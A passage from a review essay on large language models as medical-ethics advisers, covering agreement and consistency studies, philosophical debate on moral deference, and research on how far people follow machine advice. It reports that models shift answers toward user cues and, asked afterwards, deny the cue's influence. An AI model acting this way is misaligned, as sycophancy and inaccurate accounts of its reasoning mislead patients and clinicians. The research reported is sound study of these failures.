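| Agreement with experts | Gives the answers that doctors or ethicists give | The experts may be divided or wrong, and an adviser can match them for bad reasons. |
| Consistency across rewordings | Gives the same answer when only the wording changes | An adviser can be wrong every time. |
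| Quality of reasoning | Gives reasons that bear on the case and support the conclusion | A valid argument can start from a premise that the patient would reject. |
| Sensitivity to morally relevant facts | Notices the facts that matter and responds when they change | Somebody has to decide which facts matter, and an adviser can notice a fact but give it the wrong weight. |

An adviser can do well on one standard and badly on another. An adviser that always recommended continuing treatment would be perfectly consistent and would agree with experts whenever treatment happened to be right, but it would ignore everything about the patient.

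### Agreement with doctors

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) put together 44 short cases about patient autonomy, each ending in a yes-or-no question. Five doctors from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered them, and the majority's answer served as the standard. The researchers then gave the same cases to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5.

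Gemini matched the doctors in 22 of the 44 cases. Half right may sound like a modest success, but on yes-or-no questions an adviser can match many answers by luck. Researchers correct for this with *kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each side says yes. The top of the fraction is the adviser's gain over chance, and the bottom is the largest gain possible. Gemini's observed rate and chance rate were both 0.5, which gives a kappa of 0, so it did no better than chance. The paper's scale labels this "slight" agreement, which overstates it. Llama matched 26 cases, with a kappa of 0.14, and GPT-4o matched 27, with a kappa of 0.32. One extra match can go with a much higher kappa because the chance rate depends on how each model divides its answers between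 yes and no.

The doctors agreed well with one another (kappa 0.77), as did the three models (0.73), but the models' shared judgments differed from the doctors'. Agreement among several chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Mugu and colleagues then revised the prompts until they could not reduce the mismatches any further. Gemini rose to 38 matches, GPT-4o to 39 and Llama to 40, with kappas between 0.73 and 0.82. Gemini's kappa, for example, is (0.864 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.73. But the researchers measured this improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to revise the prompts. METHAD did clearly worse on new cases than on its training cases, and the revised prompts might also do worse on new cases.

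One of the published revisions raises a further doubt, about whether Gemini can identify a moral problem that the question doesn't point to. A nine-year-old girl has broken her elbow at school, and her teacher has brought her to hospital. She needs surgery, but it is not an emergency. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her best interest. This answer overlooked the fact that nobody had obtained her parents' consent. When the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority to proceed", Gemini answered no. But anyone who can ask the question that way has already noticed the moral problem, and noticing such problems is a large part of an adviser's job. The original question is ambiguous, though, and a doctor would recognise it as a question about consent partly from experience of how such questions arise.

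### Agreement between newer models

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared more recent systems. They wrote 60 dilemmas about clinical practice, medical technology, research and public health, each with a proposed action that the models had to answer yes or no to. They put each dilemma three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Pairs of models agreed 79.0% of the time on average. Chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, so the models achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance (kappa = 0.55).

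Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, which answered yes 16.7% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the other four models. In 19 cases, one model disagreed with the other four, and in 13 of those it was Llama. Yet Llama gave the same answer in all three runs of every case, whereas DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer at least once in 9 of the 60 cases. Judging advisers by repeatability alone would therefore put Llama in joint first place, even though it was the most frequent outlier. Stated confidence was no better as a guide. Gemini had the highest median confidence, at 0.95, but changed its answer in a tenth of the cases, while Claude never changed an answer despite a median confidence of only 0.75.

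The study had no answer key, so it cannot show whether any model's answer was right, even when the models agreed. Its three-person panel included no trained ethicist. The cases were short, with a median of 18 words. At that length, the case of the ventilated patient might read: "A woman unconscious after a stroke left no directive. Her children disagree about whether she would want ventilation." The question would be whether to withdraw the ventilator.

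This version leaves out her prognosis, her remark after the nursing home visit and her fight against cancer. A good consultant would begin by asking about these, but a model that did so would break the instructions. It also could not recommend a time-limited trial, which many committees would consider. A forced yes or no on 18 words can reveal a model's general leanings, but it doesn't test how well the model draws out missing facts. Two models may also answer no for different reasons. When the researchers compared the explanations in seven cases where all five models had answered no, the main justification differed materially in two.

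### Agreement with written rules

Where a country has detailed rules, a tester can check advice against them. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, turned 168 articles from Chinese regulations on reproduction into 986 questions, 906 of them open-ended. They counted an answer as risky if it contained a factual error, contradicted the regulations, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning.

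The 29.91% rate of unsafe or misleading advice reported in the study's abstract is for the worst of eight models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 3.75%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 4.75%, while GPT-4 Turbo's was 16.00%. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. This could be a problem for hospitals, which may prefer small models because they can run them on their own machines and keep patient data in-house.

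The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another LLM did the scoring. It was right about 90% of the time on whether an answer complied with the rules and 88% on whether the guidance was safe. A risk rate below 5% is smaller than the scorer's error rate. The standard is also local, so the same advice might be lawful and widely accepted in another country.

Some of the errors would be errors almost anywhere. When an infertile couple asked about using sperm from the wife's brother, one of the better models encouraged them without pointing out that this meant conception between close relatives. Several models gave different answers to two questions about the same limit on how many women could receive one donor's sperm. The models also rarely justified their advice. GPT-4 Turbo earned credit for citing a law, guideline or ethical principle in only 7 of its 906 answers, although Xu and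 colleagues found that models could recite specific regulations when asked directly. Without a citation, a patient would have had no easy way to check the advice.

### Answers that change with the wording

An adviser should give compatible answers to two questions that describe the same choice. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that language models often don't in their 2025 PNAS paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They compared models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with representative samples of Americans. The models showed a stronger *omission bias*, a tendency to prefer harm from inaction over harm from action. Most models also tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show, so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question.

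Asked about the ventilated patient, a model strongly biased towards "no" might reject withdrawing the ventilator and, in a separate conversation, reject continuing with it. The omission bias could push towards continuing, because switching off a machine looks like an act, although many medical ethicists see no moral difference between stopping a treatment and never starting it. Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, so developers may be able to reduce them, and newer models may behave differently. The omission bias is also only a tendency. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues tested fourteen models on five medical versions of the trolley problem, and every model sometimes chose the utilitarian option.

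These results make the yes-or-no studies harder to interpret. All five main models in Mitsuyama and colleagues' test answered "no" more often than "yes". The models could be biased towards "no", or the proposed actions may have been questionable. Also asking each question in reverse would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Small additions to a prompt can also change the answer. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B which of two groups of people to save from death. They asked without a cue, with a cue favouring the first group, and with the same cue favouring the second. A typical cue was "I personally would prefer to save" one group, or a claim that people in a survey preferred it. On average, a cue shifted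 the models' choices by 15 percentage points, while repeating the original question shifted them by about 1 point. In a test built on social stereotypes, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the younger person 47% of the time without a cue. Adding one sentence about what a helpful assistant would favour changed that to either 2% or 95%, depending on whom the sentence favoured.

Sycophancy may explain some of this, but not all of it. Among the statistically significant shifts in the life-saving task, 17.7% went against the cue, as if the model had overcorrected. Someone who suspects a model of favouring their side therefore cannot correct for this by discounting its answer by a fixed amount. Asking the model whether the cue influenced it is not much help either. When Blandfort and colleagues followed up on a sample of these backfires, in 78% of cases the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected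 the choice.

With step-by-step reasoning, emotional appeals and users' stated preferences had less influence, but sets of example decisions had much more. If a hospital puts past cases into the system prompt so that the model follows local practice, those cases may well steer the model, so whoever selects them has considerable influence over the advice.

The life-saving task is artificial, since the models had to choose between groups defined by a trait such as age or wealth and could reply only with a letter. The effect was slightly smaller, at 12.3 points, in a set of everyday dilemmas. Consistency is also hard to use as a standard, because someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant. The name of the minister who is asking should not affect advice on vaccines, but a survey of public preferences arguably should have some effect, because the minister acts on the public's behalf. If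 the daughter of the ventilated patient says what she would prefer, an adviser should ignore it as pressure but may need to consider it as evidence of what her mother wanted.

### Facts that go unnoticed

Besides staying consistent when irrelevant details change, an adviser has to respond when relevant ones do. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested this in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025) by altering familiar puzzles and medical dilemmas. In one well-known dilemma, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered version, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

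Soffer and colleagues put each question to seven LLMs ten times. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they say the models often gave the "expected" answer to the familiar version. Famous dilemmas appear many times in training data with much the same discussion, so a model can produce a fluent answer to the wrong case. This is a serious weakness in an adviser because real cases often differ from textbook ones by only a detail or two. However, the researchers chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the results do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The models, which include OpenAI's o1, are also more than a year old.

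A larger test of newer models had more favourable results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, to list the morally relevant features of each case. Then they added distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat on another subject, and asked again. A model that can pick out what matters should give much the same list both times.

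To compare the lists without a human or AI judge, the researchers converted the listed features into vectors (rows of numbers that represent meaning) and measured how similar the vectors' directions were, with 1 meaning identical. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, because moral language is repetitive. Lists for the clean and distracted versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, so the content of the features mostly stayed the same even though their number often changed. Scores for a far smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell close to the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of distraction, which shows that the method can detect failure.

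Kilov and colleagues present this as a correction to more pessimistic studies, including earlier work by some of the same team. They acknowledge that stability is not enough, since a model that gave the same vague list for every version of a case would score perfectly. The method doesn't check whether the features are the right ones, and GPT-5.4 both wrote the cases and was tested on them.

The result is compatible with the large shifts that Blandfort and colleagues found, because one test measured which considerations a model noticed and the other measured which option it chose. A model could mention the mother's remark and her fight against cancer every time, yet weigh them differently depending on which of her children was asking. On this evidence, recent models seem better at noticing considerations than at weighing them consistently, though no study has tested both on the same cases.

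### The quality of the reasoning

A system can reach the right verdict by luck rather than good reasoning, so Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark, AMAeval, that scores two steps of the reasoning process they propose: turning an abstract value into a rule for the situation, and checking an action against that rule. In one example, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient to die. The value of sanctity leads to a rule about upholding life, which helping the patient to die would violate.

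Applying a rule is usually easy once an adviser has settled on one. For the ventilated patient, respect for autonomy might mean following her remark about the nursing home, or it might mean not treating a casual remark as a refusal. The daughter and the son disagree about which of these rules to adopt.

The models were also weaker at the first step. The automatic scorer accepted 70% of Qwen 2.5-32B's own arguments at the first step and 97% at the second. This model had the best overall score, 62.19 on a scale that combines judging existing arguments with writing new ones. Larger models generally did better, although in three of the four families the largest model scored lower than the second largest.

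The scores are rough, because the scorer was a small language model that agreed with human judges only 75% of the time. It also came from the Qwen family, like the winning model, which could have helped Qwen models if they write in a style the scorer favours. The human judges had at least graduate-level education, and their ratings reflect what they found convincing. Someone could rate each step of the sanctity argument as sound and still think that sanctity is the wrong value to start from.

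Galatolo and colleagues tested only open models from 2025 and earlier, and left out those trained to reason at length. Their results are a poor guide to current chatbots, which may be much better at both steps.

### Advice that readers prefer

Some of the most widely reported results come from asking people which advice they prefer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one written by GPT-4 and the other by a university student. Without knowing which was which, participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on most qualities, including trustworthiness and intelligence.

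Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4o answer 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. Nine hundred people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Only the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Scientific American reports that the preprint claimed LLMs had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers more cautiously to *perceived* expertise.

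That qualification matters because a rating of correctness is still an opinion. The raters had no answer key, so the study could not detect cases where most of them preferred the worse advice. People tend to like advice that agrees with what they already think, and a columnist who tells readers something uncomfortable may be rated lower even when he is right. GPT-4o also had an advantage because developers train chatbots to produce answers that human raters prefer. A high rating from another group of raters confirms that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the advice is good.

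Style may account for part of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this claim in its title. Researchers can reduce the problem by making the two sources sound alike. For the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions to compare the usefulness of the advice on 20 dilemmas from his column. Experienced judges may spot weaknesses that others miss. But their judgments of usefulness are still impressions, and people can find advice useful because it gives them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do.

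## Whether moral advice may be accepted on trust

A reader can prefer a chatbot's advice to a columnist's and still think it over before acting. *Deference* skips that step. It means acting on somebody's moral verdict because they gave it, without grasping the reasons for it. The case for deferring to an AI moral adviser has three premises:

1. If someone judges a moral question more reliably than we do, their verdict gives us a reason to act on it.
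2. Somebody could show that an AI adviser is a more reliable judge than the person consulting it.
3. People lose nothing important by acting without grasping the reasons.

If all three are true, the patient's doctor may withdraw the ventilator because the system recommends it, much as the doctor would act on a blood test without knowing how the laboratory's equipment works.

### Knowing what is right without knowing why

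Philosophers discuss this question under the name *moral testimony*, which covers whatever people tell one another about right and wrong. Much of it is unproblematic. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, gives the example of students who accept a history professor's view of which Nazi was the worst. They are relying on the professor's knowledge of what each one did, which McGrath calls *impure* deference. Deference is *pure* when both people have the same facts and one simply takes the other's moral judgment to be better. In her example, a man sees nothing wrong with eating meat but gives it up because his wife tells him it is immoral. When people ask why he is a vegetarian, he can only say that his wife told him. That seems odd, although nobody would find it odd if he turned left because she has a better sense of direction.

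A doctor who relies on a chatbot for survival figures defers to it only on matters of fact. The difficult case is a doctor who has all the facts and still accepts the chatbot's moral verdict on trust. Sreenivasen (2023) observes that even philosophers who defend this kind of deference usually try to explain what is objectionable about it.

One explanation for why people refuse to defer on moral questions is that these questions have no right answers, so nobody can be an expert in them. McGrath thinks they do have right answers and that pure deference can in principle give people moral knowledge. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds that if there were no moral knowledge or truth, the sensible response would be to stop making moral judgments. People who refuse to defer want to make up their own minds instead.

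Hills's own explanation is that deference does not provide *moral understanding*. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and identify the reasons for the conclusion. They can also do this in similar cases. A doctor who understands why a time-limited trial is right for the ventilated patient could say whether it would still be right if the patient had signed an advance directive, but a doctor who knows only that a system recommended the trial could not. People acquire these abilities through practice, and hearing the right answer is usually not enough.

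Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of an action. Kant describes two shopkeepers who give the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the dutiful one deserves moral credit. For Hills, a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right also falls short, even if he means well, because he is not responding to what makes it right.

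This makes deference less than ideal, but *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, points out that it does not make deference bad. Hills accepts something close to this. A person who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not copy a temperate person who can. Similarly, some poor moral judges would do better to find a good adviser and follow the advice than to judge for themselves. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its subtler forms. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he could not see why.

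Another reason not to put too much weight on a doctor's own understanding is the effect on patients. If deferring to moral advice would spare a patient weeks of treatment that she would have refused, that seems to matter far more than the moral worth of the doctor's action.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness differently, arguing that moral deference seems suspicious because it is deference to a peer, someone no better placed to judge. McGrath gives a comparable example in which two people look out of the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. If this is correct, there is nothing wrong with deferring to an adviser who is a better judge. The first premise then looks sound, and most of the difficulty lies in the second.

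### Whether advice needs a life behind it

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) denies that reliability is the right test for moral advice. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. The father will probably live another decade in worse health if he gets intensive treatment. Otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night. Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's thinking shallow, though they would not say that of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments.

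Sparrow gives two reasons for the difference. The first is that a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Adam stays responsible for the choice, and any remorse he later feels will be about what he did, not about the app's deliberations. The second is that the weight of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. A sentence that is profound when spoken by someone whose life shows that they understand it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. People judge whether a speaker has that understanding partly by face, voice and conduct. A machine has no life or body of the relevant kind, so nobody can distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one, and its advice has no more authority than a book's.

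Sparrow is right about responsibility, but the same point applies to a doctor who follows a human ethicist. Adam therefore cannot hand over the decision, but he need not ignore the advice.

The argument about authority is easier to challenge. In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), the ethicist Nikolaj Møller objects that readers often judge an author to be wise without seeing the author's face. He also imagines Henry, a shy churchgoer who stutters and rarely gives advice but is an excellent judge of Christian morality. Henry has no air of authority, yet those who know him well have good reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that what matters is whether the adviser is a better judge.

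Møller shows that authority and good judgment do not always go together. But the authors have lived human lives, and Henry has spent years trying to live by his faith, so these examples do not show that a moral adviser can do without lived experience. Experience does seem to matter for some advice. A woman who once agreed to have her own mother's ventilator switched off can tell the son and daughter what it has been like to live with that decision. An LLM can pass on what such people have written, which may help, but it has no such experience itself. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* also treats first-hand experience as important for moral understanding.

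Sparrow concedes that theoretical advice, such as an explanation of how to weigh consequences, is worth the same whoever gives it. His argument therefore counts mainly against verdicts given without reasons, and is much weaker against a system that points out considerations.

### How anyone could show that an adviser is reliable

McGrath accepts moral deference in principle but thinks that moral experts are especially hard to identify. The main difficulty is that there is no independent way to check an expert's answers to hard moral questions. By contrast, anyone can test a weather forecaster by looking outside the next day. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* notes that trust in ordinary experts rests on the assumption that others can check their claims against evidence.

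The problem looks even worse if, as Cholbi argues, a moral expert must know and use the correct or best moral theory. Anyone certifying an AI adviser would then apparently have to determine which theory that is, and someone who could do that would have much less need of the adviser.

Disagreement among experts adds to the difficulty. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) takes McGrath's arguments to imply that he cannot regard his own moral judgment as more credible than that of the many people who disagree with him, and he challenges that conclusion. If McGrath is right, the problem affects everyone, so a doctor would have no good grounds for either dismissing a system that disagreed or ranking it above dissenting colleagues.

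Hills is less pessimistic. She points out that an adviser doesn't have to be right about everything, but needs the right experience and good judgment on the question at hand. Møller suggests looking for two credentials: relevant moral experience and freedom from distorting influences such as racial bias. An AI system has no moral experience in his sense, but researchers can test it for distortions. The results so far are not encouraging, including those from Blandfort and colleagues' tests with small cues. Passing every such test would show only that a system was free of those particular faults.

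Another approach, testing the adviser on cases with agreed answers and then trusting it on the rest, may fail because hard cases can differ from easy ones in ways that affect whether its advice is right. An adviser with a good overall record could still get most cases of one type wrong, much as METHAD performed poorly on refusals of highly beneficial treatment.

Better evidence might come from disagreements. An ethics committee could write down its view of each case before consulting the system. It could then record how often the system's reasons changed its mind, and whether it still held the new view months later. If the committee often changed its mind and rarely regretted it, it would have some grounds for trusting the system in an emergency that left no time for discussion. This would be far from proof, because a system could persuade the committee without being right. The committee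 would also need to see the system's reasons, so it could come to trust the system only after a period of not deferring to it. Until someone tries something like this, the second premise is only a possibility.

### What is missing from a bare verdict

Even if someone showed that a system was reliable, verdicts without reasons would still be a problem for a hospital, because its staff have to explain what they do to patients, relatives and colleagues. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) illustrates this with a case based on one author's work as a clinical ethicist.

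A 17-year-old had been HIV positive since birth and had taken antiretroviral drugs all his life. During a hospital stay for something minor, he began to refuse them. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to continue. The ethicist agreed that it can sometimes be right to force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially when one dose is enough. But this patient would need the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and they could not help him in the long run without his cooperation. The staff could now explain to his family why his case differed from cases where force would be justified.

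A system like METHAD might have told the staff that autonomy outweighed the medical benefit, perhaps with the exact weights. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to saying that a football team won because it scored more points. Calling an option right already means that the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons against it. The staff need to know *why* they are stronger, and they cannot learn that from the weights. The vaccine minister would have the same difficulty in parliament.

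LLMs offer explanations, so a hospital might use one to explain another program's recommendation. Byrnes and Robinson reject this idea with the example of an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean so that he can leave in time to play golf. He then searches online for medical reasons to give the patient. The reasons he finds have persuaded doctors in other cases, but they are not why he recommended the operation. In their view, an LLM that explained another program's recommendation would similarly be making up a justification after the fact.

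This is a good objection to treating the explanation as a report of how the program reached its verdict, but the explanation may still be sound. If the nurses had read in a chatbot's explanation that forcing the drugs on the boy would mean doing so twice a day indefinitely, they could have checked this and judged its importance for themselves. They would then have been acting on a reason instead of deferring to the chatbot.

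The obstetrician also shows that human advisers can be opaque. People often reach a moral verdict quickly and look for reasons afterwards, and an ethicist may not know exactly why one consideration seemed more important than another. So it would be unfair to demand that only machines explain perfectly what caused their verdicts. But Byrnes and Robinson think human advice differs in an important way because it is part of a conversation. An ethicist gives reasons that the staff have to answer, and the staff correct the ethicist's picture of the case. The programs that Byrnes and Robinson discuss have only the information somebody has typed in.

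Chatbots have narrowed this gap, because staff can argue with them and add details. But a sycophantic chatbot may change its answer in response to a bad argument, and an ethicist can notice things at the bedside that nobody thought to mention.

Byrnes and Robinson also pose a dilemma about authority. If staff may disregard the system, they will follow it only when it agrees with them, so there is little point in consulting it. If they may not disregard it, nothing will stop its mistakes, including those caused by a typing error. A hospital could employ ethicists to check every recommendation, but would then lose the savings that made the system attractive. The first half of the dilemma seems too quick, because undecided people have no settled view for the advice to agree with, and an unexpected verdict can prompt them to look at the case again. Experiments would be needed to show how much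 the advice changes people's views. The second half is harder to answer, and it applies to any system whose advice staff feel unable to reject.

### Whether moral skill would fade

Deference may also weaken people's moral judgment over time. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of *moral deskilling*, in which people who leave moral problems to technology lose practice at noticing what matters and judging its importance. Landes and colleagues think this would be worse than losing the ability to read a map, because moral judgment is part of being human and not, like map-reading, only a means to an end. They also point out that users who merely followed a system's verdicts would be no better at judging if the system became unavailable.

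The evidence that relying on AI advice weakens moral judgment is indirect. Landes and colleagues cite research linking habitual GPS use to poorer spatial memory, but no measurements of a similar effect on moral judgment. They also mention a study in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs play, which suggests that machines can build skill as well as erode it. But the players still had to choose their own moves after learning from the programs. Hills thinks trusting a good adviser may be a first step towards sound judgment of one's own, with understanding coming later, but that depends on people taking the later steps.

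Deferring to moral advice may also harm others. Landes and colleagues draw on an argument by the philosopher Iskra Fileva that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, and that those who always defer are free-riding on everyone else's. If many hospitals deferred to the same system, fewer people would be able to spot its errors.

The third premise is therefore false as it stands. People lose something when they defer, and an institution that defers every day loses more than a person who defers once. The loss may sometimes be worth accepting, for example in an emergency.

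### Designs that try to avoid deference

Several philosophers have tried to design advisers that help people without requiring this kind of trust. Giubilini and Savulescu based theirs on the *ideal observer*, an imaginary being that Roderick Firth used to define right and wrong. Firth's observer knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. The software would imitate its impartiality and consistency but start from the user's own principles, so the user would need to trust it only about what those principles imply.

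Landes and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Users may feel that they have done their moral work once they have set up the adviser, and they can follow its verdicts without seeing how these connect to their values or asking whether those values are good. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that the adviser could help people reach *reflective equilibrium*, in which they adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. For instance, a user might revise a principle because it led to a verdict that seems wrong. This is plausible only for users who can see which principle produced the verdict and who bother to look.

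Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, the forerunner of Lara's SocrAI. It would question the user's facts, concepts and logic, point out biases, and suggest how to carry out a decision once the user had made one. Such an assistant is not much use to somebody like Peter, who may answer every question sincerely and still not see the sexism, or to a doctor who needs an answer within the hour. Its defenders can reply that it is meant to train people for future decisions, and that questions about what he has overlooked might eventually teach Peter to see what the women see. That is a fair defence of the assistant as a teacher, but Peter should still believe the women in the meantime.

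Landes and colleagues generalise the Socratic idea. They distinguish *authority machines*, whose advice users are supposed to follow, from *inspiration machines*, whose output gives users something to think about. An inspiration machine need not be reliable. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises, without taking his word for it, that she has made a mistake.

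This avoids having to prove that the system is reliable, but it relies on users to reject bad suggestions, and people who consult an adviser may be poorly placed to do that. Users also have to take the system seriously enough to engage with it, but not so seriously that they simply obey it. Landes and colleagues acknowledge that this will be hard, partly because people expect AI assistants to make choices easier. They think that a system that questions users and discusses their reasons is much less likely to become an authority. That may be true, but their argument is philosophical and they did not test it on users.

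### What the doctor may tell the family

Suppose a system recommends withdrawing the ventilator from the 74-year-old patient, and the doctor has no other reason for doing so. The son asks why. If the doctor had cited a scan showing severe brain damage, the son would probably have accepted the machine's result, and it is not obvious why he should object to a machine's moral verdict.

One explanation, from Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025), is that a machine's output is not testimony, because nobody can hold the machine responsible for it. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk that something is red whenever it sees a red thing. People who know that the parrot is reliable can infer that something red is nearby, but the parrot is not committed to the claim and cannot defend it. With most machines, a human being has already vouched for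 the output, as the manufacturer, the regulator and the radiologist would for the scan. If nobody has vouched for the output, citing it might excuse the doctor, but it would not justify the decision.

Sparrow and Flenady allow that a person with a record of sound judgment may be able to vouch for a machine without knowing how it works, if they have observed over time that it is reliable. So the doctor could in principle tell the son that the team was undecided and that the system had proved better at judging such cases. The son could then ask how anybody had found this out, and at present the doctor would have no good answer. He could also ask what information the system had about his mother, since the doctor is supposed to follow her wishes rather than the best general policy for stroke patients.

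With Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser, the doctor could also explain that withdrawal follows if the mother's remark after the nursing home visit expressed a settled value. The son could dispute that and bring up her fight against cancer, and they would then be discussing his mother instead of the software. A Socratic assistant would give the doctor no verdict to report, but it might have prompted both children to say what they remembered and why they thought it mattered.

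The doctor can honestly tell the family that the team consulted a system, that it drew attention to a particular consideration, and that the team has checked that consideration and finds it convincing for reasons the family can challenge. The doctor should not offer the system's verdict as the reason for withdrawing treatment, or hide the system's role behind a respectable reason found afterwards, as the obstetrician did. If the team cannot find a reason it would be willing to defend, it should tell the family that it is still undecided. It might then propose continuing treatment until an agreed date and reviewing the decision. This would give everyone more time, but it would also keep the patient on a ventilator that she may not have wanted.

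## How much people follow moral advice from a machine

A doctor who means to treat a system's verdict as one opinion among several may still shift towards it without noticing. Psychologists measure an adviser's influence in two ways. *Stated trust* is how trustworthy people rate an adviser on a questionnaire, or whether they say they would consult it again. *Reliance* is how far their judgment moves towards the advice. In most experiments, people who distrust a machine's moral advice still follow it about as much as they follow a human's.

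### What people say about machine advisers

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four online studies of stated trust with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding the people hiding with it in a cellar. After giving their own opinion, they read an adviser's recommendation and a short reason for it. The adviser either endorsed the killing for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong. Some participants believed their advisers were human experts and the others believed they were AI systems, but both groups read the same advice.

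Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and would blame somebody more for following their advice. These differences were reliable but modest. The coefficient for the extra trust in human advisers was 0.12 in the first study and 0.29 in the second, and the researchers had based their sample sizes on an effect of 0.3, which they considered small to medium. By a rough calculation from their test statistics, whether the adviser was human or AI explains 4% to 5% of the variation in trust not explained by the other factors.

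Human and AI advisers both lost trust when they recommended killing one person as a means of saving others. Participants trusted them more when the death was only a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas away from six patients and into a room with one person in it, but mainly because most participants agreed with that advice. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants put more trust in the adviser who refused to kill in both kinds of case.

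The second study, with 1,030 people, added gentler dilemmas, such as whether an engineer should spend a week building houses for charity or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. Participants again preferred the non-utilitarian adviser, but in these dilemmas their agreement with its advice explained the whole preference. In the dilemmas about killing, disagreement didn't fully explain their distrust of utilitarian advisers, which was stronger for humans than for AI, perhaps because people expect machines to be utilitarian anyway. Myers and Everett suggest that a machine could therefore raise options that people keep to themselves for fear of how they would look. For example, it might suggest to an ethics committee that another patient has a better claim to the intensive care bed.

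Participants' agreement with the advice predicted their trust far better than whether it came from a machine. But people who agreed with an AI adviser were less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who agreed with a human, apparently because they thought the machine's good advice was partly luck.

### How far judgments move

The early evidence on reliance came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) questioned ChatGPT two weeks after its release in 2022 and, by rewording the question, got answers both for and against the sacrifice. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. They analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify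 both the adviser and the advice, so the results describe people who were paying attention.

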